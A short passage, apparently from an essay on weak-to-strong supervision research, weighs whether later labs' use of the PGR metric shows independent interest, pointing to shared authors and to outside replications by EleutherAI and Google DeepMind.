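Anthropic's decision to use PGR in 2026 is weaker evidence of independent demand for the design than it might seem, because Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner co-wrote both the OpenAI paper and Anthropic's study of automated researchers. Anthropic also repeats the original analogy between small models and human supervisors. Two of the people who developed the design still found it useful after more than two years.

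Meta's researchers later chose to base one of their tasks on Anthropic's environment, but the experiment reached them through two of its original authors. EleutherAI's replication is better evidence of outside interest, because the group rebuilt the three training runs with open models. The debate study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who used their own version of PGR, is also better evidence.
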